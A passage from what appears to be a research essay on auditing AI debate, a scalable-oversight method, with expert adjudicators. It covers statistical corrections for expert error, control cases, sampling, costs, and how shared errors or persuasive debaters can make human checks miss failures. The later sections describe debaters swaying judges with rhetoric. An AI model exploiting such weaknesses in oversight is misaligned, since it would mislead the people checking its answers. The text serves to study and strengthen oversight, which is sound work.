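However, uncertain cases are unlikely to be typical. An obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can locate, might also leave an adjudicator unsure. If the auditor drops these cases, the audit may overstate debate's reliability by excluding the cases where debate fails most often. Adjudicators might also choose "uncertain" to avoid hours of work. Caution did little harm to Zhai and colleagues' benchmark, because leaving out a sound question only made it smaller. But an auditor who leaves out a verdict may miss a debate failure, and in training that verdict would already have rewarded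 one of the debaters.

Suppose adjudicators review 500 verdicts, accept 350, reject 50 and are uncertain about 100. Dropping the uncertain ones gives a failure rate of 50 out of 400, or 12.5%. But the rate over all 500 would be 10% if every uncertain verdict were right and 30% if every one were wrong, and the auditor should report that range. Asking the uncertain experts how likely the verdict is to be wrong can narrow it. If their answers average 40%, the best estimate is 90 failures out of 500, or 18%, provided the experts are good at judging their own uncertainty.

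An adjudicator should also say why a case is uncertain. The auditor can remove a question from the count if it has no right answer, but should keep the verdict in if the expert lacked time or knowledge, because the question may still have a right answer.

### Letting AI help the adjudicator

AI models are good at finding mistakes that tired experts overlook. For example, Epoch AI's AI-assisted review of FrontierMath found many errors that mathematicians had missed. An AI assistant could check an adjudicator's algebra, run a program on unusual inputs or search for a paper that contradicts the winning debater.

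With this kind of help, experts can do better than either they or the AI would alone. Ophthalmology 360 summarises a 2018 experiment by Sayres, Taly and colleagues, in which doctors graded photographs for the same eye disease that Krause and colleagues studied. For moderate or worse cases, the doctors' accuracy was 79% without help and 88% when they could see an AI model's grades. Retina specialists who used the model did better than both unassisted readers and the model alone. The doctors also became more confident and took longer over each case.

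An AI assistant can improve an expert's rulings when the two make different mistakes. In a debate audit, however, the arguments also come from AI systems, and an assistant built in a similar way may find the same bad argument convincing. Suppose 100 verdicts are wrong, and in 20 of them the assistant shares the winning debater's mistake. An expert working alone catches 15 of those 20 errors and 60 of the other 80, or 75 in all. With the assistant, the expert catches 72 of the 80 but only 5 of the 20, because the assistant keeps confirming the wrong answer. The total rises to 77, so the assistant seems to help slightly, but the expert now misses 15 of the 20 shared mistakes instead of 5.

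Using a different company's model may not solve this. Kohli found that the errors of two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A similar worry applies to the results of *HLE-Verified*. On questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models improved by similar amounts. We should expect this if the old answer keys were wrong and the new ones are right. But AI models could also propose repairs, so some of the rise might come from new keys that contain mistakes the models share. The experts had the final say, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The researchers work at Alibaba, and the models they tested included Alibaba's Qwen models.

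An auditor can reduce the danger by asking the assistant for things the expert can check, such as a calculation, a quotation or an input that makes a program fail, rather than a bare opinion that the verdict is right. The expert should see the assistant's work, like the judge's verdict, only after ruling, and then say whether it changes the ruling. Medical researchers also have to decide whether and when to show a new test's results to the panel that defines the correct diagnosis in a trial. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the protocol for a trial of two kinds of bowel scan, explains that showing the panel the scans can make the scans look too accurate, while hiding them can lead to wrong diagnoses. The METRIC team considered having the panel decide first and see the scans afterwards, but judged this impractical for a trial of that size. A debate auditor could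 use this two-step procedure only for verdicts on which the experts differ and a random sample of the rest.

### What an audit costs

The science benchmark GPQA gives a rough guide to what experts cost. It cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting its lead author's salary, and the experts earned almost $100 an hour. Each question took around two hours of their time: 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each of two specialist checks, and 20 minutes for each of three attempts by people from other fields.

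At $100 an hour, an audit in which three experts each spend an hour on 500 debates would cost

500 × 3 × 1 × $100 = $150,000

which is more than the whole of GPQA. If 15 minutes per ruling were enough, the cost would fall to $37,500. If each ruling took a full eight-hour day, which is plausible for research mathematics, it would rise to $1.2 million.

The auditor can save money without changing any majority ruling by starting with two experts and calling in the third only when they differ. If they differ on 100 of the 500 verdicts, the audit takes 1,100 hours and costs $110,000. The third expert could not have outvoted the other two on the remaining 400, but might have known something they had missed, as single dissenters sometimes did on Humanity's Last Exam. Sending a random 50 of those 400 verdicts to the third expert would cost another $5,000 and give some idea of how often this happens.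 A 20-minute discussion among all three experts on each of the 100 disputed verdicts would add $10,000.

Replacing one expert with an AI model would be cheaper still, but settling extra disputes would use up some of the saving. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that, in the NHS screening study, a third expert had to step in more often when one of the two readers was an AI.

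A bigger budget doesn't guarantee better experts. Most people who know a subject best already have good jobs and don't need extra income, so the auditor has to find some who care about the work. In a narrow field, the few who agree to take part may have trained or published together, which makes it harder to find three experts whose mistakes are independent.

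## How does expert error change the failure rate an audit reports?

Even a well-chosen panel makes some mistakes, so the share of verdicts it rejects will differ from the share that are wrong. An auditor who knows how often adjudicators err can correct for this. The correction involves four quantities:

- *f* is the true failure rate, the share of verdicts that are wrong.
- *s* is the catch rate, the share of wrong verdicts that adjudicators reject.
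- *a* is the false-flag rate, the share of right verdicts that they reject.
- *r* is the share of all verdicts that they reject, which is what an uncorrected audit reports.

Rejections come from both wrong and right verdicts, so

*r* = *s* × *f* + *a* × (1 − *f*)

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives *r* − *a* = (*s* − *a*) × *f*, and therefore

*f* = (*r* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula because the share of people who test positive for a disease is a poor estimate of the share who have it. Rogan and Gladen introduced the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

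When a debate offers only two answers, *s* and *a* can both be calculated from the expert's error rate. Suppose an expert answers the question without seeing the verdict and is wrong with probability *e*, whatever the judge decided. The expert rejects a wrong verdict by giving the right answer, so *s* = 1 − *e*, and rejects a right verdict by giving the wrong answer, so *a* = *e*.

This shortcut fails when there are more than two answers, because an expert can also reject a wrong verdict by choosing a different wrong answer. With four answers and random mistakes, only a third of the expert's mistakes would match the judge's, so *s* would be 1 − *e*/3. Real mistakes aren't random, so the auditor would have to measure *s* separately. The shortcut also fails if the judge and the expert tend to get the same questions wrong.

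Now suppose judges decide 1,000 two-answer debates and get 20 wrong, and experts are wrong 10% of the time. The experts flag 18 of the 20 wrong verdicts and 98 of the 980 right ones. The uncorrected audit reports 116 failures, or 11.6%, which is almost six times the true rate. Correcting with *e* = 10% recovers the truth:

*f* = (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02

Expert error can also make the reported rate too low, if the wrong verdicts that adjudicators accept outnumber the correct ones they reject. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found this problem when checking the labels of a benchmark of difficult images. In part of the benchmark, an annotator who could not see the labels put the share of wrong labels at 41%. Correcting for the wrong labels the annotator missed raised the estimate to 57%.

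The two kinds of mistake sometimes partly offset each other. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether recommended items were in a shop's catalogue. It made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points. An audit can therefore report roughly the right failure rate even if many of its individual rulings are wrong.

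### Why rare failures are hard to measure

An auditor never knows *e* exactly. The table shows what happens to the same 116 flags when the auditor assumes different values.

| Assumed expert error rate | Calculation | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | (0.116 − 0.05) / 0.90 | 7.3% |
| 8% | (0.116 − 0.08) / 0.84 | 4.3% |
| 10% | (0.116 − 0.10) / 0.80 | 2.0% |
| 12% | (0.116 − 0.12) / 0.76 | −0.5% |

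When failures are rare, misjudging the experts' error rate by two percentage points can double the estimated failure rate or make it negative. The same mistake matters much less when failures are common. If 400 of the 1,000 verdicts were wrong and the experts erred 10% of the time, they would flag 420. Correcting for an assumed error rate of 8% or 12% would then give a failure rate of 40.5% or 39.5%, both close to the true 40%.

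Almost all of the error in the reported failure rate comes from the false-flag rate, because 980 of the 1,000 verdicts are right and each could be falsely flagged. If the auditor correctly put the false-flag rate *a* at 10% but put *s* at 80% when it was really 90%, the estimate would be 2.3%, which is close enough to the true 2% for most purposes.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a negative failure rate, which is impossible, means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed rate, whatever the true rate was. Experts with a 12% error rate would flag about 120 of 1,000 debates even if every verdict were right. Since they flagged 116, either their error rate is lower than 12% or they happened to make slightly fewer mistakes than usual.

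The flag rate therefore puts a rough ceiling on the false-flag rate, provided that experts are more likely to reject wrong verdicts than right ones. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applied this reasoning to mass testing data from Slovakia. The researchers assumed that every positive result was false and looked for the lowest positive rate among 79 counties, allowing for chance. The test's false-positive rate could not be higher than that. A debate auditor could similarly look for the subject in which experts flag the fewest verdicts. But if that subject is also the easiest, the false-flag rate in other subjects may be above this ceiling.

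Comparing two judges is easier than measuring one. Suppose the same experts flag 18% of another judge's verdicts on similar debates. Subtracting one judge's equation from the other's removes the false flags that both have in common:

*f*₂ − *f*₁ = (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (*s* − *a*) = (0.18 − 0.116) / 0.80 = 0.08

The second judge fails 8 percentage points more often. Assuming an expert error rate of 8% or 12% would change this estimate only to 7.6 or 8.4 points. An auditor who can't tell whether a judge fails 1% or 4% of the time may still be able to tell which of two judges is better, as long as the experts make mistakes at the same rates on both sets of debates.

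### Measuring experts with control cases

An auditor can measure *s* and *a* directly by giving the experts control cases, which are debates whose right answer is known without relying on expert opinion. In mathematics, the answer could come from a computer-checked proof. In programming, the auditor can run the program, and in physics or medicine, an experiment or a patient's later history may settle the question. The auditor mixes the control cases with the other debates without telling the experts which are which. The share of wrong control verdicts that the experts reject estimates *s*, and the share of right ones that they reject estimates *a*.

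Control cases need checking too, because a computer-checked proof settles only the formal statement given to the computer, which may differ from the question the debaters argued about. In the set of formalised theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, AI models found mistakes in 11 translations that people had already reviewed.

Wrong verdicts are also scarce. If judges are right 98% of the time, 1,000 control debates will contain only about 20 wrong verdicts for estimating the catch rate. The auditor could make more by reversing some right verdicts, but experts would catch these planted errors more easily than real ones, because the better argument in the debate would usually support the right answer.

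A bigger danger is that control cases may be easier than the debates the auditor cares about. Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately often include cases that are clearer than those doctors see in practice. Questions that a proof or measurement can settle also tend to be precise, while contested questions may depend on judgement or an unstated assumption.

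Easy control cases make the experts look more accurate than they are. Suppose the experts are wrong on 5% of the control cases but 10% of the real debates, and the true failure rate is 2%. The auditor would estimate 7.3%, because about half of the experts' false flags would count as debate failures. Easy controls also make the experts seem to catch a larger share of failures than they do, which lowers the estimate, but this matters much less when failures are rare.

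An auditor can spot the problem by having two experts rule separately on both the control cases and the real debates. If the experts' mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of two-answer questions when each is wrong 5% of the time, and on 18% when each is wrong 10% of the time. An auditor who sees 9.5% disagreement on the control cases and 18% on the real debates should look for harder controls. Equal disagreement doesn't show that the controls are hard enough, because the experts could share more mistakes on the real debates.

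Error rates may also fail to carry over if the control cases omit a type of case found in the full set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 scientists, used an AI classifier to decide whether points from different reviews of a paper were similar. On control pairs, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct the classifier's results on 65,704 pairs. Some of these pairs compared points from two human reviewers, but none of the control pairs did, so the researchers describe the transfer as plausible but untested.

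Training the debaters can change the experts' error rates even if the experts stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of control results for several models assumes that the evaluator errs at the same rates on all of them. Debaters who have learned to argue more persuasively may mislead experts who read the transcript, so an auditor would need new control cases after each substantial round of training. Experts who answer the question before reading the debate avoid this particular problem.

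### How many control cases are enough?

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for how uncertain a corrected rate is. Most of their paper concerns AI judges and treats human labels as perfect, but an appendix extends the method to people who make mistakes. Applied to debate failures, their formula is

Var(*f*) ≈ [ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *f*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *f*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ ] / (*s* − *a*)²

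Here *n* is the number of debates in a random audit, *m*₁ the number of control cases with wrong verdicts and *m*₀ the number with right verdicts. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and the true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. The first term in the brackets comes from auditing only a sample of debates, and the other two come from measuring the experts on a limited number of control cases.

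The table applies the formula to the running example, in which 1,000 audited debates have a true failure rate of 2%. Every row except the first also includes 20 control cases with wrong verdicts.

| Control cases with right verdicts | Standard error | 95% margin around the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | ±3.4 points |
| 200 | 2.9 points | ±5.7 points |
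| 50 | 5.4 points | ±10.5 points |

With 1,000 debates, an auditor could not distinguish a 2% failure rate from zero, even if they knew the experts' error rates exactly. With 200 right-verdict controls, the standard error would be at least 2.6 points, no matter how many debates the auditor checked. To get the margin of error down to ±1 point, the auditor would need about 12,000 audited debates and 12,000 controls. At $100 an hour and an hour per ruling, that would cost about $2.4 million.

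When failures are rare, nearly all the control cases should have right verdicts, because the false-flag rate contributes most of the uncertainty. Choi and colleagues derive the ideal ratio, in this example 98 right verdicts for every two wrong ones. An auditor would already have to know the failure rate and the experts' error rates to use the exact ratio. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead proposes dividing the control cases adaptively.

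Published corrections can depend heavily on a few controls. Edwards and colleagues use a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier study had tried the test on 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The correction lowers the rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If none of the 32 had tested positive, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been about −1%. In the study of AI recommenders, one error rate for a film catalogue was estimated from just three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

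A survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, became controversial because false positives could have explained its results. In April 2020, 50 of 3,330 volunteers tested positive, or 1.5%. Researchers adjusted for differences between the volunteers and the county's population and estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. But if the test had a false positive rate of 1.5%, it would have produced about 50 positives even if none of the volunteers had been infected.

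The test's makers and others had tried it on blood samples known to be free of the antibodies, and 2 of 401 came back positive. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, accounted for the uncertainty in these figures and found that the data were consistent with any infection rate from 0 to 1.8%. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), who included the survey's lead author, used slightly different test figures, with 371 known negatives, in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*. They developed a method that stays reliable when the numbers are small, and it gave a range that also included zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) likewise found that the survey could not rule out a rate of zero, though its author thought zero implausible on other grounds.

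More control data did not settle the question. The survey's later analysis pooled 13 studies of the test's false positives and three of its ability to detect antibodies, as if the error rates were the same in every study. Gelman and Carpenter argue that the studies were inconsistent with constant rates. When they let the rates vary freely between studies, the range widened to 0–16%, mainly because three studies are too few to estimate how much detection varies. The range narrowed to 0.1–2.1% when they assumed that the rates vary only modestly. An auditor who measures experts' error rates on physics and medicine controls and then applies the average to debates about law has the same problem, because the rates may vary between fields.

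The correction also depends on how well the adjudicators can tell right verdicts from wrong ones, which *s* − *a* measures. An adjudicator who approved every verdict in the running example would be right 98% of the time, but *s* and *a* would both be zero and the correction would be meaningless. Choi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem among AI judges. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time about whether GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions were correct, but correcting for its mistakes took about four times as many human labels as having people check a random sample of the answers directly.

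Of 56 pairings of a judge with another model, only six reduced the number of human labels needed on the text benchmark, and none did on a benchmark with images. These calculations did not include the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to use as controls. Replacing experts with an AI adjudicator would therefore often increase the work for experts, who would still have to settle the control cases.

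### Which debates should the auditor check?

Auditors with a limited budget may want to check only doubtful debates, such as those in which the judge was unsure. In the running example, suppose the judge was unsure in 200 debates and got 12 wrong, and was confident in the other 800 and got 8 wrong. To isolate the effect of sampling, suppose also that the experts make no mistakes. An auditor who checks only the doubtful debates finds a failure rate of 6%, three times the true rate of 2%. If the auditor assumes that every confident verdict is correct, the reported rate is 1.2%, which is too low. Judges can be wrong even when nearly certain, as some were in Michael and colleagues' reading experiment.

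Choosing cases on which AI models disagree with the recorded answer has a stronger effect. Guo found wrong labels on 11.1% of the images in a large benchmark, but on 61% of those where all 66 image classifiers tested disagreed with the label. Choosing cases this way is useful for finding mistakes, but it overstates how common they are.

Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain it with an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Among everyone who had a biopsy, the cancer rate is 55 out of 115,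 or 48%. The correction instead applies the rate in each group to the whole group:

(100 × 50/75 + 400 × 5/40) / 500 ≈ 23%

This works if a patient's chance of having a biopsy depended only on the scan result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that results can be biased if doctors also used other information about patients to choose whom to biopsy. Similarly, if a debate auditor checks a few confident verdicts because they looked odd, those verdicts don't represent the other confident ones.

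Random sampling within confidence groups solves this problem. The auditor groups the debates by the judge's confidence, draws a random sample from each group, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of all debates. In the example, this gives 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. As Choi and colleagues point out, the confidence figures don't have to be accurate, because the method uses them only to form groups. Random selection is essential. If an auditor picked 100 of the 1,000 debates by hand and found 10 failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the other 900 debates were failures, to 91%, if all of them were.

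Auditors should usually sample each confidence group in proportion to its size. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, 80.5% of which were correct. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when the labels were divided equally between confidence groups and 2.46 points when they were divided in proportion to group size. Most answers were in the high-confidence groups, so equal division left too many labels in the small groups.

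The auditor can improve on proportional sampling a little by checking a larger share of the debates in groups whose results vary more. In the debate example, the ideal sample would draw about 37% of its cases from the doubtful group, which has 20% of the debates. Since the auditor doesn't know the failure rates in advance, Choi and colleagues suggest checking about ten cases per group first.

Experts probably make more mistakes on doubtful debates, since what confuses a judge may also confuse an expert. Suppose they are wrong on 20% of the doubtful debates and 7.5% of the confident ones, which is still 10% overall. They would flag about 47 of the 200 doubtful verdicts and 67 of the 800 confident ones. Correcting both groups for the 10% average error rate would give failure rates of 17% and −2%, when the true rates are 6% and 1%. The weighted total would be 1.8%, close to the true 2%, so the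 auditor might not notice the large errors in the two groups. To avoid this, the auditor needs control cases in each group.

Another approach is to check the experts' flags more thoroughly, for example with an experiment or a long discussion by a panel. In the running example, a perfect second check of all 116 flags would confirm 18 failures and clear the other 98 verdicts. The auditor would also send a random 100 of the 884 unflagged verdicts for the same check. This sample would most likely contain no failures, giving an estimate of 1.8%. If it contained one, the auditor would infer almost nine failures among the 884, and the estimate would be 2.7%.

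This takes 216 thorough checks and avoids most of the correction formula's problems, because the auditor no longer has to guess how many flags are false. But it needs a second check that is much more reliable than the first, and it becomes unstable if the experts miss many failures. In Cronin and Vickers's screening example, the scan appears to detect 77% of cancers if biopsies of patients with normal scans find two cancers, but 87% if they find only one.

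### Estimating error without known answers

On many questions, neither an experiment nor a better panel can supply the right answer. Choi and colleagues note that an auditor with one ruling per case then can't determine the true failure rate without adding assumptions. Collecting several rulings per case makes this possible, because the pattern of agreement among the experts helps show how often each one is wrong.

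The simplest version uses two experts who rule separately on two-answer debates. Assume that they are equally accurate and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2*e*(1 − *e*). If they disagree on 180 of the 1,000 debates, then

2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.18

which is true when *e* is 10% or 90%. The auditor has to assume that the experts are right more often than wrong, and so chooses 10%. The correction formula then gives the true failure rate of 2%, although nobody has supplied a single right answer.

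With three experts, the auditor can drop the assumption that they are equally accurate. Each expert can accept or reject a verdict, so there are eight patterns of rulings. The shares of verdicts with each pattern add to 100%, which leaves seven independent figures. There are also seven unknowns, which are the failure rate and each expert's catch rate and false-flag rate. A computer can find the values that best reproduce the observed shares.

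Two experts are enough to estimate both the failure rate and the experts' own error rates if the auditor has two sets of debates with different failure rates, such as one judged by a strong judge and one by a weak judge. Each set gives three independent figures, and the six together determine the two failure rates and the four expert error rates. Veterinary researchers use this design, called the Hui-Walter model. The example in UC Davis' *Diagnostic Test Se and Sp Estimation* compares microscopy with a genetic test for a parasite in trout. The method assumes that each expert has the same error rates in both sets.

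All of these methods assume that once the truth is fixed, one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Shared mistakes violate this assumption and make the experts look more accurate than they are, because experts who make the same mistake agree. Suppose both experts are wrong together on 4% of debates, whether or not the judge was right, and make independent mistakes on the rest, so that each is still wrong 10% of the time. They will disagree on only 11.25% of debates, so the auditor will estimate their error rate at 6% and, from the same 116 flags, the failure rate at 6.4%, more than three times the true rate.

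*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) tested the assumption of independence on AI judges by asking seven models, ten times per item, whether an answer matched a reference. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten replies from one model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A method that assumed independence underestimated the models' total error rate in all 42 settings. Its 95% ranges for how often the models accepted wrong answers should have contained the true figure about 40 times, but never did.

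Different experts should share fewer mistakes than repeated replies from one model, which are an extreme case. To correct for shared mistakes, Zhang and Martinez estimate the correlation between replies along with the error rates. This raised the share of ranges that contained the true value to 90% on the balanced part of the benchmark. However, the method needs at least five ratings per item instead of three, and it fails if the ratings are always identical.

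In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) weaken the independence assumption. They let mistakes depend on observable features, such as a text's length or difficulty, and require independence only among items that are alike in those respects. They also allow any amount of shared error within a group of labelers, provided at least three groups make mistakes independently of one another. In a debate audit, these groups might be physicists, engineers and an AI model, none of which sees the others' rulings. The method still fails if all three rely on the same mistaken textbook.

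With three experts, the auditor can't test the assumption that their mistakes are independent, because estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven figures. With a fourth expert, there are six figures left over for checking the fitted model. A mismatch would reveal a problem, but Egami and Shin caution that a good match doesn't prove independence. Adding an expert who can barely tell right verdicts from wrong ones can also make the estimate less precise.

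If there is serious doubt that the experts' mistakes are independent, Egami and Shin recommend collecting some trustworthy answers, even if only for a small sample. An auditor can use these answers to test whether the mistakes are related and to correct the estimate without assuming independence.

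## Which debate failures would experts miss along with the judge?

Suppose experts check 1,000 debates and reject 15 verdicts, all of which are in fact wrong. The audit data would be the same whether there were 15 debate failures and the experts caught them all, or 50 and they caught 30%.

| Experts' catch rate | Failures that would produce 15 flags |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 30% | 50 |
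| 10% | 150 |

The auditor can't use the correction formula from the previous section to tell which of these rows applies. Without false flags, the formula divides the flag rate by the catch rate, which the auditor doesn't know.

A second expert helps only if the two experts miss different things. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An auditor can estimate the number of debate failures in the same way, by multiplying the number of debates each expert flags and dividing by the number they both flag. If two experts each flag 15 debates and have only four or five in common, the estimate is about 50 failures. If they flag the same 15, the estimate is 15. But they would also flag the same 15 if there were 50 failures and neither expert could detect the other 35, and the estimate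 would then be far too low.

### When the flags are a lower bound

If experts never reject a right verdict, every flag is a real failure, so at least 15 of the 1,000 verdicts were wrong. If the 1,000 debates are a random sample from a larger set, the auditor also has to allow for sampling error, and can say with reasonable confidence that at least about 0.8% of the larger set failed. The flags don't give a comparable upper bound, because experts may have missed other failures.

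If experts sometimes flag correct verdicts, the number of flags is no longer even a lower bound on the judge's failures. Experts who wrongly reject 1.5% of correct verdicts would flag about 15 of 1,000 debates even if the judge had never failed. Questions with two defensible answers also produce false flags.

The auditor can still get a lower bound on the number of wrong verdicts by confirming flags with firmer evidence than another opinion, such as an input that makes a program fail. If such tests confirm nine of the 15 flags, at least nine verdicts were wrong, whatever the false-flag rate.

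### What shared mistakes do to the figures

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. Suppose two blood tests for the same antibody each detect 80 out of 100 infected people. If their misses were unrelated, both would detect 64 people and both would miss four. But some people haven't produced the antibody yet, so both tests tend to miss them. Perhaps both detect 74 people and both miss 14.

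A researcher who treats the older test as the truth would now conclude that the new test finds 92.5% of infected people (74 of 80), although it really finds 80%. The researcher would count the 14 infected people whom both tests missed as healthy, and the new test's negative results for them as correct.

The statistician Pamela Vacek analysed this effect in 1985. For two tests with catch rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, the chance that both detect an infected person is

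*s*₁ × *s*₂ + *c*

where *c* is the covariance, the amount by which joint detections exceed what independent tests would produce. Here it is 0.74 − 0.64 = 0.10. Vacek showed that methods which assume *c* is zero make tests look more accurate than they are when the tests tend to err on the same people.

In a debate audit, the judge is the new test and the expert is the older one. Suppose each debate has two possible answers, the judge is wrong with probability *f*, and the expert is wrong with probability *e*. The chance that both are wrong is *fe* + *c*, where *c* is now the covariance between their mistakes. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

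*r* = *f* + *e* − 2*fe* − 2*c*

Each percentage point of covariance between the judge's and the expert's errors therefore lowers their rate of disagreement by two percentage points. The table shows the effect when each is wrong 10% of the time.

| Covariance | Both wrong | Disagreement | Judge's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 82% |
| 0.04 | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.09 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

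The judge's true accuracy is 90% in every row. Independent expert errors make the judge look less accurate than that, and shared errors make it look more accurate. In the middle row, where the correlation is 0.44, the two effects happen to cancel out. Kohli found about the same correlation between two AI models from the same developer.

When failures are rare, a much smaller covariance can ruin an audit. In the previous section's running example, judges got 20 of 1,000 debates wrong, and experts with a 10% error rate flagged 116. Suppose the experts are still wrong about 100 debates, but 14 of those are among the judges' 20 failures. The experts then flag six wrong verdicts and 86 right ones, 92 in all. The covariance is only 0.012, yet the catch rate falls from 90% to 30%. An auditor who corrects for a 10% error rate and assumes the errors are independent would then estimate a failure rate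 of −1%.

An auditor who knows the experts' overall error rate, *e*, but not how many mistakes they share with the judge, can still give a range for the true failure rate. On two-answer questions, it must lie between *r* − *e* and *r* + *e*, where *r* is the share of debates the experts flag. The low end applies if the experts and the judge are never wrong together, and the high end if the experts are wrong only when the judge is. If experts with a 10% error rate flag 116 of 1,000 debates, there could be anywhere from 16 to 216 failures. Egami and Shin mention a 2026 method by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that derives similar limits for labels written by AI models. It allows any amount of dependence between the models but needs outside information about their accuracy.

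The debate experiments described earlier give no figure for *c*, because none had experts rule on the same debates as the judges. An auditor can at best look at how shared mistakes arise and test for each cause.

### Persuaded by the same transcript

An expert who reads the debate sees the same arguments as the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how far presentation alone can move a verdict. They had AI models debate who committed the crime in short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, keeping the facts of the stories the same. Some speeches relied on facts introduced early, and others used logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or extra length. Each of 369 lay judges read one debate.

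The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2). It worked for both true and false accusations. The results were too uncertain to establish the effect of any one technique. The researchers kept only speeches that swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They didn't test detectives or lawyers, who might be harder to sway.

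An expert who checks every factual claim could still be misled. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of true evidence can shape how people interpret it.

Other failures occur because the transcript leaves out evidence. Khan and colleagues traced most of their judges' wrong debate verdicts to the debater with the right answer, who had usually chosen poor quotations from the story. An expert who read only the debate would lack that evidence too. A careful reader could do better on another 25 or so wrong verdicts, in which the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence.

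Kenton and colleagues examined 24 mistakes by their strongest AI judge in the 2024 experiments. Twelve were on logic puzzles, and 11 of those were the judge's own reasoning errors. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw, so an expert reading the transcript would probably have caught many of them. The other 12, on questions about common misconceptions, were more varied. In six, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguity in the question. In one, nobody could have decided the case without looking something up.

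An auditor can test for persuasion by randomly assigning some experts to answer the question without reading the debate. If these experts reject 5% of verdicts and those who read the transcripts reject 1.5%, the transcripts are changing rulings. The comparison doesn't show whether the rulings get worse, because a debate can inform experts as well as mislead them. It also doesn't reveal mistakes that both groups would make.

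### Misconceptions that a whole field holds

Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. If two AI systems had debated the question in 1980, a lay judge who had heard the usual advice would probably have chosen stress and acid. A panel of stomach specialists would have agreed, whether or not they saw the transcript.

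A debate may also fail to correct a false belief that the judge already holds. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer 13% of the time when its prompt included a false general belief about the topic, and only 8% of the time after it read a debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%. Human judges did better, improving from 41% to 58%, though only about half of them began with the false belief. The human judges were lay people reading about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). A specialist who has taught a mistaken theory for 20 years may be much harder to persuade.

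The best check is an experiment or a measurement, because the result doesn't depend on what the field believes. Specialists from a neighbouring field can also help if they learned the subject from different sources. But an auditor who orders experiments only on disputed verdicts will miss a misconception that nobody disputes. Treating patients with antibiotics would have exposed the mistake about ulcers, but somebody first had to doubt the accepted answer.

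The auditor can avoid that problem by testing a random sample of the verdicts that experts accepted. This works only where an experiment is possible and affordable, so it does little for questions about history or about which research project is most promising.

### Flaws that take too long to find

Experts could find some errors in principle, but not in the time available. For example, FrontierMath's second reviewers seem to have caught only about one faulty problem in eight. Obfuscated arguments are worse, because neither debater can locate the flaw.

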